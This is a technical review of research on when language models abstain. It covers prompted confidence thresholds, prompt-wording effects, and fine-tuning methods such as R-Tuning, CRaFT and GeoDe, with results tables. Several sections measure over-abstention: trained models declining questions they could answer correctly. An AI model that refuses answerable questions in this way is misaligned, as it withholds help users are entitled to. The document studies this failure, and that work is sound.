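A confidence threshold is meant to give finer control than permission to abstain. Suppose a model's chances of answering ten questions correctly are 95, 85, 80, 70, 60, 55, 40, 30, 20 and 10%. If it follows the threshold, it declines four questions at 0.5, seven at 0.75 and nine at 0.9. Another model ignores the number but becomes very cautious whenever the prompt mentions abstaining, so it declines the same nine questions at every threshold.

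The two models behave identically at a threshold of 0.9 but differently at 0.5, so a researcher who tested only 0.9 would conclude that both follow the instruction. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to scoring 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under that scoring, the model that follows the instruction has an expected total of 2.9 points, and the other has 0.9. To distinguish them, a researcher has to change the threshold and keep the rest of the prompt fixed.

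Moon ran this test on four families of small open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The test used three versions from each family, twelve in all, saved after successive stages of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, served as a further check. The models answered 500 questions, half from PopQA and half from TriviaQA. The prompt stated Kalai and colleagues' rule at various thresholds, with or without one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

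| Abstention rate | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the twelve, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Mean of the twelve, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B, without the line | 10% | 28% | 32% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B, with the line | 30% | 50% | 49% | 50% |

The extra line raised average abstention by about 70 percentage points at every threshold, and by 50 points when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had little effect on abstention, which fell by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it, even though errors were penalized more heavily.

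A lack of room to decline more could explain a flat rate in a model that already declines 93% of questions, but Mistral-7B, Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 and Granite-3.3-8B had plenty of room and none of their rates rose by more than 3.4 points. Moon concedes that a model putting nearly all its answers below a 50% chance of being right would decline them at every threshold and still be following the rule. With the extra line, the flat rates mostly fit this explanation, in which case the fault would lie in the model's estimates of its own chances.

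That defence fails for the prompts without the line. A model with fixed estimates that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9. Yet across five thresholds, the decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions didn't fit any fixed estimate, and for the final version of OLMo 3 the figure was 40%. The experiment can't rule out that the number in the prompt changed the estimates.

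Moon also ran a test that did not require self-assessment. For 50 questions, Moon showed the model its own earlier answer, the probability that this answer was correct, and the rule, then asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Without a real question and answer in the prompt, the average rose to 0.18. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with real questions, but raising the threshold still changed how often it abstained on its own answers by only 3.4 points. Some models can therefore compare two stated numbers to a degree but still not apply the comparison when they answer.

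Changes in wording that should hardly matter affected the abstention rate more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the average rate was 20% with the original rule, 24% when the same rule was expressed as a point penalty, 35% and 10% with two paraphrases, and 9% when a request for a short reply was added. A prompt that gave permission to say "I don't know" without setting a threshold produced a rate of 55%.

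Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that just adding an extra answer option can make models abstain on problems they can solve, even though their reasoning and middle layers still contain the right answer. They think instruction tuning teaches models to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. This would explain why models react strongly to the words "I abstain" but only weakly to the number beside them.

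### Penalties and thresholds in larger models

Point penalties work no better in several commercial models. Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, and from two easier sets in science and school mathematics. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The abstention rate barely changed with the penalty, and explicitly telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding made little difference. The models did not make full use of that confidence. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to it afterwards, all ten models scored better on Humanity's Last Exam, though still below zero at high penalties.

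Their prompt may have contributed to this. It also told the model to "provide your best answer", which pulls against abstaining.

Zong and colleagues varied both the penalty for a wrong answer and the reward for abstaining. With 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention, GPT-5 mini was wrong on 42% of the questions it answered. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left this at about 42%, while raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut it to 29%. With the higher reward, the best policy is never to answer, since a correct answer earns only 1 point, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of the correct answers it could produce. Announcing the higher reward evidently made the model more cautious, but the model did not work out which choice would earn more.

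Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, obtained a clearer response from GPT-4o. They turned SimpleQA into four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently from 0 to 100 and compare it with a threshold. The model was to give the number of its answer if its confidence was above the threshold, and to reply "5" to seek advice if it was below. As the threshold rose from 0 to 100%, GPT-4o abstained more and its remaining answers became more accurate.

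It still did not follow the rule exactly. Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence beforehand from the probabilities it gave to the four options. On questions where this was 80%, GPT-4o abstained about half the time once the threshold reached 46%, although a model following the rule would have answered until the threshold reached 80%. (Steering the same kind of confidence inside Gemma 3 27B also changed how often that model abstained.)

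The effect of the instruction therefore depends on the model and the task. GPT-4o may have benefited from a prompt that spelled out each step of the comparison, or from the multiple-choice format, which makes abstaining with "5" as easy as giving any answer. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow a stated threshold more closely.

### A prompt that works on one model can fail on another

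When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the prompt they had used for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the confidence threshold reached 80%, and on 34% above that. The effect was not statistically significant, so they would have concluded that Gemma does not respond to thresholds if they had stopped there.

Instead, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 20 paraphrases of the original instruction with the same meaning and answer format. At a threshold of 100%, where the model should always abstain, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time with 13 of the 20. The researchers kept the one that reached 100%. It differs from the original mainly in saying "should your confidence be above" the threshold instead of "if you are more than T % confident". With this wording, Gemma's abstention did depend on its confidence and on the threshold, although it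 gave its own confidence less weight than the rule requires.

Choosing a prompt by its abstention rate at the 100% threshold shows that the model *can* abstain, which was enough for their purpose. It would be a poor way to choose a prompt for practical use, because a prompt that made Gemma decline every question at every threshold would pass the same test.

### Which questions the model declines

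An instruction can clearly change how many questions a model answers, but it is harder to show that one instruction works better than another at getting the model to choose the right questions to answer.

The instruction led the models to answer questions they were more likely to get right. With the "I abstain" line, Moon's twelve versions answered only 7–9% of the questions but got 81–84% of those right. When the prompt forbade abstaining, they got about 47% of all 500 right. To test whether the instruction selected questions better than a simple self-check would, Moon asked each model whether its own answers were true and took the same number of questions with the highest probability of "True". Accuracy on those was two to four points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

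With other instructions, models were worse at choosing which questions to decline. In a separate test, Kumaran and colleagues warned GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o then declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 64% to 69%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it would have got about 40% of the declined questions wrong, compared with 36% if it had declined at random. Terven and colleagues raised the threshold for Qwen3-14B from 0.60 to 0.95 on 200 TriviaQA questions. Coverage fell from 78% to 75% and risk from 44% to 43%, or six fewer answers and four fewer errors.

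Zong and colleagues provide the best evidence that a prompt can improve a model's choice of which questions to answer. In their full prompt, I-CALM, they ask for a confidence score, set rewards for correct answers and abstentions with a penalty for errors, and add five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. They compared this prompt with releasing the same share of answers, starting with those in which the model stated the most confidence.

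| | Coverage | Risk with I-CALM | Risk with confidence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The gain is substantial for Llama-3-8B. The confidence ranking did better for GPT-5 mini, and the two methods are nearly equal for Gemini. Plain permission can be compared directly on Gemini because it happened to give almost the same coverage, 70%. Its risk was 32.5%, and a user would hardly have noticed the difference between the long prompt and the short one.

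When Zong and colleagues varied the prompt on GPT-5 mini, risk fell as abstention rose, and the results for all the versions lay roughly on one curve. Most changes of wording moved the model along that curve. A prompt can therefore change how often the model answers, but a lower hallucination rate alone does not show that the model has become better at choosing which questions to decline.

### Tuning a fair prompt baseline

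Because wording has such large effects, a study of steering or training can make its method look good by comparing it with a weak prompt. With Terven and colleagues' prompt, Qwen3-14B answered 79% of TriviaQA questions at a risk of 43%. The models they trained by reinforcement learning answered 28–46% at lower risk. A different wording might have lowered the untrained model's coverage to that range, but its risk at that coverage is unknown.

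For a fair baseline, researchers should try prompts that permit the model to abstain, specify an abstention reply, state a threshold or penalty, or give a few examples. They should test several paraphrases of each on every model. To choose among them, they should use the same labelled questions that they use to build the steering direction or the training set, and the measure that the study will report, such as risk at a given coverage. They should then test the chosen prompt on new questions, because the best of twenty wordings will usually do a little better on the questions used to choose it than on others.

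Prompts have no setting for coverage, but a researcher can get any coverage between those of two prompts by assigning questions to them at random. Suppose that one prompt answers 80% of questions with a risk of 30%, and another answers 40% with a risk of 15%. They answer 24% and 6% of all questions wrongly. Using each prompt on a random half of the questions gives 60% coverage with 15% of all questions answered wrongly, which is a risk of 25%. A steering method that answers 60% of questions must therefore have a risk below 25% to beat the prompts.

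The study should also test the method and the prompt together. Sadeghi and Becker's prompt already offered "I don't know" as an answer, so their results show what steering adds to an instruction. Moon compared a fine-tuned OLMo 3 with three kinds of prompt at a threshold of 0.75, and the fine-tuned model did not beat the best of them. The study should test trained models under several prompt wordings as well, because adding a request for a short reply raised the share of questions that Moon's fine-tuned model answered from 1% to about 93%.

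## Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know"

Instructing a model to say "I don't know" when it can't answer changes how often it declines more than which questions it declines. Refusal-aware instruction tuning tries to teach the model which questions to decline by changing its weights. It is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the target reply to each question depends on whether the same model could answer it before the fine-tuning.

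Zhang and colleagues introduced the method as R-Tuning in 2023. They objected to ordinary instruction tuning because every training question comes with an answer. A model that doesn't know the answer is still trained to give one, so it learns to guess.

### The R-Tuning recipe

Suppose that one training question asks what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in.

1. The untrained model answers the question once and says "music".
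2. The answer key says "physics", so the question goes into the uncertain set.
3. The researcher writes a new target. It keeps the correct answer, "physics", then asks whether the model is sure of it, and ends with "I am unsure". For a question that the model answered correctly, it ends with "I am sure".
4. The researcher fine-tunes the model on these targets.
5. At test time the model first gives an answer. The researcher then adds the same "are you sure" question, and the model completes the words "I am".

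This version still trains the model to answer "physics", a fact it did not have, and the user gets an answer with a warning attached. The probability of "sure" can also be part of a confidence score, so coverage is adjustable. Zhang and colleagues tried a second version that replaces the answer to an uncertain question with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known." The model then actually abstains, but only at the coverage it learned in training.

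### The 2023 results

Zhang and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B and used nine datasets, including ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. Their figures for LLaMA-13B on ParaRel with the replacement version work out as follows.

| Share of all questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5% | 58.5% | 0% |
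| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| R-Tuning, replacement version | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |

R-Tuning gives about one fewer correct answer for every error it avoids, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. The tradeoff looks much better against the untrained model, where R-Tuning removes most of the errors and lowers correct answers by only three points, but ordinary fine-tuning is the fairer comparison.

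The untrained model had been right on 78.5% of the questions that the R-Tuned model answered. Abstaining on the rest therefore lowered the risk from 58.5% to 21.5%, and better answers lowered it further to 12.9%. About one in eight abstentions were on questions that the untrained model had answered correctly.

The models were worse at choosing which questions to decline on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Of the questions LLaMA-13B declined, it had previously got 31% right, though some of those correct answers were lucky guesses among four options. OpenLLaMA-3B answered only 6% of the questions and got 22% of those right, no better than picking an option at random.

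For the version with "sure" and "unsure", Zhang and colleagues report average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 on MMLU, against 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On ParaRel the scores were 94.4 and 94.0, because the ordinary fine-tuned model's probabilities already ranked its answers almost as well.

### A retest with graded labels

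*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) repeated R-Tuning on Llama 3.2-3B, with a special "I don't know" token in place of "I am unsure". It compared the result with a method that grades knowledge instead of splitting it in two. The model answers each training question five times. If $k$ is the share of correct replies, the question counts in training with weight

$$w = \frac{5k+1}{6},$$

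and the target gets the "I don't know" token only if all five replies are wrong.

If we count a flagged answer as an abstention, the reported rates imply the following.

| | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general), R-Tuning | 50% | 90% | 22% | 33% |
| HaluEval, graded labels | 11% | 56% | 57% | 54% |
| MedQA (medicine), R-Tuning | 75% | 90% | 13% | 63% |
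| MedQA, graded labels | 22% | 51% | 55% | 73% |
| SciQ (science), R-Tuning | 44% | 74% | 45% | 21% |
| SciQ, graded labels | 4% | 22% | 89% | 33% |

R-Tuning flagged between 44% and 75% of the model's correct answers. On MedQA, 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong, but 80% of all the answers were wrong, so flagging at random would have been almost as precise.

Graded labels cause far less over-abstention than R-Tuning, but they also let many more errors through. Much of the difference comes from a change in coverage, but on HaluEval the graded model is also better at selecting which questions to answer. If R-Tuning's coverage there were raised to 57% by ignoring its flags on a random subset of questions, its risk would be about 62%, compared with 54% for graded labels.

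The labels explain most of the shift in coverage. A single reply from Llama 3.2-3B is wrong on about 69% of the HaluEval questions, but when the model replies five times, all five replies are wrong on only 48%. A labeling rule that uses one reply therefore trains the model to say "I don't know" to many questions that it sometimes answers correctly.

Placing the token at the end of the answer worked better than replacing the answer with it. With the token at the end, the model writes its answer before flagging it or leaving it unflagged.

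### Why training causes over-abstention

Over-abstention also occurs with methods other than R-Tuning. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned to abstain, on questions that come with retrieved documents. Correct abstentions rose from 36% to 89%, but the model attempted only 44% of the answerable questions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had an accuracy of 43% on the answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined.

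*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces over-abstention to two conflicts in the training data.

They call the first one static. Two questions can look almost the same to the model and still get opposite targets, because it happened to get one right and the other wrong. Imagine five questions about the birthplaces of minor footballers. The model got one right and four wrong, and its activations are so similar that it has to give all five the same probability $q$ of abstaining. The part of the training loss that depends on $q$ is

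$$-4\ln q - \ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.8$. With greedy decoding the model then declines all five, including the one it knew. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" targets for every ordinary answer in their refusal-aware training sets, so a mixed group like this one would tend to end in abstention.

The dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. For example, before fine-tuning, a model might give the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.30. The question counts as unknown, so its target becomes "I don't know". After some training on questions in the same format, the model would give the correct option a probability of 0.55, but the target stays the same. Every further pass over the data teaches the model to decline a question it could answer.

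To find out how common this is, Zhu and colleagues ran a "rehearsal" in which they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions it already answered well and then tested it again. Of the MMLU questions where the model had initially given the correct option a probability below 0.5, 69% improved. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, only 12% did. Both figures overstate the conflict because they count any improvement, however small.

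### CRaFT's remedy and what it costs

CRaFT, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, removes both kinds of question from the training set before the real fine-tuning begins.

- It measures how often the model is right on each question and how certain it is. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity of ten sampled replies.
- It runs the rehearsal and drops the unknown questions on which the model improved. The multiple-choice question above rose by 0.25, so it would go.
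- From what remains, it keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest.

Certainty helps with the static conflict because, as Zhu and colleagues argue, it changes gradually between similar questions, while correctness can flip. But keeping the unknown questions the model is least certain about leaves out many confident errors, so the training set has few of the mistakes that are hardest to catch.

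Here are the results for Llama 3 8B, as shares of all questions.

| | MMLU, correct / wrong | TriviaQA, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66.8% / 33.1% | 66.8% / 33.2% |
| Prompt that permits abstention | 50.0% / 17.0% | 53.9% / 20.8% |
| Fine-tuning, labels from correctness alone | 63.9% / 21.6% | 45.4% / 13.2% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% / 9.6% | 43.5% / 10.9% |

CRaFT is meant to reduce over-abstention, but on MMLU a model trained with it declines 37% of the questions, compared with about 15% for one trained on the standard labels, and gives fewer correct answers. This may be because CRaFT can drop the only known question in a group. In the footballer example, it does so if that question has middling certainty, and the other four are all labelled "I don't know". That removes the contradiction, but the model learns even more firmly to decline the whole group.

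Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for an error. Zhu and colleagues compare methods with a "truthful helpfulness score", which simplifies to

$$\text{score} = \text{correct} - L \cdot \text{wrong}, \qquad L = \frac{\text{correct at the start}}{\text{wrong at the start}}.$$

The score uses the penalty rule, with the penalty $L$ chosen so that the starting model scores zero. For Llama 3 on MMLU, $L$ is about 2, and CRaFT raises the score from 20.4 with the standard labels to 34.0. With a penalty of 1, the same replies would score 42.3 with the standard labels and 43.7 with CRaFT, and with a penalty below about 0.9 the standard labels would score higher.

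The comparison with prompting also varies by dataset. CRaFT has a clear advantage on MMLU, where it answers 63% of the questions at a risk of 15%, while the prompt that permits abstention answers 67% at a risk of 25%. On TriviaQA, that prompt, standard fine-tuning and CRaFT all lose slightly more than one correct answer for each error they avoid, relative to the plain prompt. Declining at random would lose two. The fine-tuned models maintain this rate while declining many more questions, which is harder because the easiest errors to avoid are usually eliminated first.

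Fine-tuning itself, rather than over-abstention, evidently caused some of the loss in correct answers on TriviaQA. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on the ordinary answers, with no "I don't know" targets, correct answers fell from 66.8% to 55.0% and wrong ones rose to 38.1%.

Testing the two filters separately only partly supports the explanation. On MMLU, each filter raised the score on its own. On TriviaQA, filtering by certainty alone lowered the score from 18.8 to 12.8, while the rehearsal filter alone raised it to 20.5, even though the dynamic conflict is much rarer there. One possible reason is that the published procedure also drops unknown questions whose correctness did not change in the rehearsal, so it may do more than remove dynamic conflicts.

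### Letting an internal classifier choose the targets

Labels from checked answers contain luck. A model may guess right about something it doesn't know, or lose a point on a fact it knows because it put the answer in an odd form. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, take the labels from the model's activations instead. Their method, GeoDe, works like this:

1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and the researchers check the answers.
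2. They train a probe to predict from an activation $x$ whether the answer was correct. It predicts "known" if $w \cdot x + b$ is positive and "unknown" if it is negative, where $w$ and $b$ are learned.
3. They apply the probe to the remaining training questions and compute how far each activation lies from the boundary between the two predictions:

$$d = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

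4. They keep the 25% of questions that are farthest from the boundary. Those on the "known" side keep the correct answer as their target, and those on the "unknown" side get "I don't know".

The training target can depend on the probe's result instead of whether the model answered correctly. If the model guesses a birthplace correctly but its activation lies far on the "unknown" side, the target is "I don't know". If the model answers incorrectly but its activation lies far on the "known" side, the target is the correct answer. Researchers still need an answer key to train the probe and to write the targets for known questions.

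An and colleagues measure success with a reliability score from 0 to 100, which combines an F-score for answering correctly with an F-score for abstaining on questions the starting model got wrong. In the TriviaQA results below, the probe reads the last token of the question.

| Reliability score | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for abstention | 48.8 | 63.2 |
| R-Tuning, replacement version | 74.4 | 75.0 |
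| Probe labels, no filter | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| Probe labels, farthest 25% (GeoDe) | 77.1 | 77.6 |

R-Tuning performs well compared with prompting here. Replacing its labels with the probe's labels helps one model and hurts the other, so the consistent gain comes from discarding the doubtful questions.

Labels from checked answers can be filtered too. An and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. Training on these scored 76.2. GeoDe scored 77.6 when the probe read the activation before the answer and 75.6 when it read one after the answer. So when both kinds of label are filtered, the probe's labels do slightly better or slightly worse than checked answers, depending on where the probe reads. They take less computation, because a trained probe can label a question without generating any answers.

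The reliability score can also hide a large drop in correct answers. In a test where Llama 3 8B received a passage containing the answer, GeoDe scored 69.3 and R-Tuning 63.7, with the probe reading after the answer. GeoDe answered 9.2% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 11.8% for R-Tuning, but it also answered fewer correctly, 55.8% compared with 61.0%. It lost two correct answers for each error it avoided, so R-Tuning would be preferable unless an error does more than twice as much harm as a correct answer does good.

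### Graded targets and preference pairs

According to Zhu and colleagues, the variant in *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) has the model answer each question several times and adjusts the training target to the share of correct replies. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) mentions later work that selects training questions by their gradients, meaning the changes they would make to the model's weights.

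Several groups use direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of replies to the same question and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. When the model cannot answer a question, the preferred reply admits uncertainty and the rejected one is a wrong answer. Supervised fine-tuning only shows the model what to say, whereas training on pairs also makes the specific wrong answer less likely. A developer could penalise over-abstention directly by adding pairs for questions the model can answer, with the correct answer preferred over "I don't know". Someone still has to decide which questions the model can answer, so bad labels would do similar harm.

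### Uncertainty or the look of a hard question?

A fine-tuned model might have learned to decline when something in its own activations signals uncertainty, or it might have learned to decline questions about obscure people, unusual names or certain subjects. Either rule would lower the training loss, because the questions a model gets wrong often look hard.

Zhang and colleagues' data show how closely a model's uncertainty follows the general difficulty of a question. They took the questions that LLaMA-13B had got right, labelled certain, and those it had got wrong, labelled uncertain, and gave both sets to GPT-3.5, a model from another company. On ParaRel, the entropy of GPT-3.5's answers averaged 0.44 for the certain questions and 0.74 for the uncertain ones, and the difference went the same way on three of the other four training datasets. Questions that were hard for LLaMA therefore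 tended to be hard for GPT-3.5 too. A model could do well on them by learning which questions are generally hard, without using its own uncertainty.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested what the training picks up by separating two kinds of error. In an unassociated hallucination, the answer isn't based on anything the model remembers about the person. For example, it may say that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. In an associated hallucination, the answer comes from a strong association with the person, so the model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. To sort the model's actual errors, they stopped it from passing information from the person's name to the rest of the sentence. If its prediction changed more than it did on average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated.

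They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 unassociated errors with refusals as targets and 1,000 correct answers left as they were. On new questions, the model declined:

- 82% of those where it had made an unassociated error,
- 28% of those where it had made an associated error,
- 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

The model treated associated errors just like correct answers. Training on associated errors instead hardly helped, since the model then declined only 33% of new ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the training can detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, but not whether what it recalls is true.

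This internal difference is real, but it can also be detected without looking inside the model. Monthly visits to a subject's Wikipedia page separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.48 for associated errors. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) The 82% could therefore come from recognising obscure names.

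The associated errors matter most for famous subjects. In the most popular third of Cheang and colleagues' data, a hundred questions produce about 48 errors, of which 14 are associated. If the fine-tuned model declined at the rates above, about 16 errors would remain, 10 of them associated.

Other experiments test whether a model can predict its own errors better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which answers each of them would get right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. If fine-tuning had let Llama use information about its own knowledge that Qwen lacked, Llama should have predicted better, although Qwen's greater general ability could have outweighed a small advantage. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) finds that much apparent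 self-awareness comes from features of the question.

However, some evidence shows that a fine-tuned model can use more than a question's wording to decide what to flag. When *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* added a paragraph with the relevant facts to the HaluEval prompts, the model trained on graded labels answered many more questions correctly, and the share of correct answers it flagged fell from 11% to 3.5%. A model that relied only on wording would have kept flagging the same questions, including many that it could now answer. But the trained model may simply have learned to doubt itself less when a prompt contains a paragraph of facts.

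An and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on questions that GeoDe discards, the 25% nearest the boundary, where the probe is least reliable. The reliability score was 73.2, compared with 73.3 for unfiltered probe labels. If training on poor labels works nearly as well as training on average ones, the targets may do less to define which questions are unknown than to make abstaining a normal reply, with the model's existing signals determining when it abstains. Those signals could still reflect the difficulty of the question.

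Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by taking two models of similar ability, fine-tuning each once on its own labels and once on the other's, and testing them on questions that only one of them can answer. A model should do better after training on its own labels if it has learned to detect its own uncertainty, and about equally well with either set if it has learned what hard questions look like.

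## Whether learned abstention carries over to new domains

If a fine-tuned model declines to answer because something in its activations signals ignorance, it should also decline on subjects its training never covered. If it has only learned what hard questions look like, it may fail to decline when they look different. Tests outside the training data can therefore help distinguish these explanations, and they matter in practice because users ask about all kinds of subjects.

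Suppose a developer trains a model to say "I don't know" with questions about the citizenship of politicians. There are four ways in which the abstention might carry over:

- to new questions of the same type, such as the citizenship of other politicians;
- to new subjects or datasets, such as questions about drug interactions;
- to other prompts, for example when a user leaves out a line like "say 'I don't know' if you are unsure" that the training prompts contained;
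- through later training, for example when a company fine-tunes the model again on its own documents.

The previous section dealt mostly with new questions of the same type. Fine-tuned models abstain more on those, often too much, but we can infer little from this about the other three cases.

### New subjects and datasets

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill", meaning one that doesn't depend on the task and that a model learns better from several datasets together. To test this, they split the subjects in ParaRel and MMLU in half, trained on one half and tested on both. The scores are again average precision.

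| R-Tuning / ordinary fine-tuning | Trained subjects | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 93.2 / 92.9 | 69.4 / 68.4 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 93.6 / 93.3 | 74.6 / 78.1 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 94.4 / 94.0 | 77.3 / 64.1 |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 25.0 / 24.2 | 24.8 / 26.1 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.7 / 66.4 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 68.9 / 51.9 | 77.4 / 67.4 |

On new subjects, R-Tuning does better in four of the six comparisons, two of them by a wide margin. The drop on ParaRel and the rise on MMLU are harder to interpret, because average precision also goes up when a model gets more answers right.

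Zhang and colleagues then trained on a mixture of five datasets (ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA and two sets of claims to verify) and tested on HaluEval, which was not in the mixture. R-Tuning again had the higher average precision. But the questions in HaluEval's question-answering part come from HotpotQA, so this is weak evidence of transfer to a new kind of question. The R-Tuned models also declined 87–99% of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. None of the questions in this second test were answerable, so it could not measure how often the models decline questions they could answer.

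Later tests are less favourable. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a rival reinforcement learning method, tested R-Tuning and other methods on TriviaQA, biomedical questions and school science questions that were not in the training data. Compared with a plain prompt, the existing methods either lost a lot of accuracy or failed to reduce hallucination. This need not contradict the earlier result. Average precision measures how well a model ranks its answers, and a model can rank them well on a new subject but still decline far too many or too few questions.

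*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports better transfer for a small Qwen2.5 model trained by reinforcement learning. The model declined more unanswerable questions across eight domains and stayed about as accurate on answerable ones, with modest losses in safety-sensitive domains. It almost never abstained on MMLU questions, which is desirable only if it could answer most of them.

Retrieved documents can make a model trained to abstain decline too many questions, even when the questions are familiar. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B ten irrelevant documents with each question. The original model declined 35.5% of the questions it should have been able to answer, and R-Tuning raised this to 67.8%. Without documents, the R-Tuned model declined only 10.5% of them. Training with irrelevant documents already in the prompts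 lowered the rate to 27%. But when one of the ten documents was helpful, the model trained this way still declined 17% of the questions it should have answered, whereas the original model declined none.

### How far abstention should spread

Abstention can also spread too far. A model that learns to decline questions about an obscure footballer should probably decline similar questions about other obscure footballers, but not questions about football in general.

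*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025) introduces SELECT, a benchmark that measures how far abstention spreads to related topics. The model is made to decline questions about a harmless topic, such as rivers, even though it may know plenty about it, so SELECT does not test abstention on questions the model cannot answer. Generalisation is the share of questions about subtopics, such as the Nile, that the model then declines. Specificity is the share of questions about broader or neighbouring topics, such as oceans, that it still answers.

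These are averages over the four open models on which Vasisht and colleagues tried every method (two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B).

| | Declines the topic | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 78% | 54% | 79% |
| Instruction with worked examples | 92% | 72% | 67% |
| Steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference pairs | 63% | 46% | 85% |

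The steering method first checks whether the model's activations look like those for the chosen topic, and adds a refusal direction only if they do. It declines questions on the topic as often as fine-tuning does, but it misses more subtopics and declines fewer questions on neighbouring topics.

Vasisht and colleagues think fine-tuning offers the best trade-off because its generalisation and specificity scores are closest together. That criterion is questionable, since a method that scored 50% on both would have no gap. Adding the two scores instead gives 147 for steering and 149 for fine-tuning, so the better choice depends on which kind of mistake does more harm. Fine-tuning also had some advantage because its training set included questions about the subtopics.

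The ranking changes for combined topics such as drinking alcohol in parks. On these, the fine-tuned model answered only 48% of the questions about broader and neighbouring topics, and steering had the smallest gap between generalisation and specificity, at 10 points.

The gaps in a model's knowledge don't follow a topic tree. A model may know the length of one river but not another, so a method could do well on SELECT and still be poor at identifying questions the model can't answer.

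### When the instruction disappears

A model may learn to abstain only when the prompt includes an instruction to do so. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, even though half of the training prompts had also lacked the instruction.

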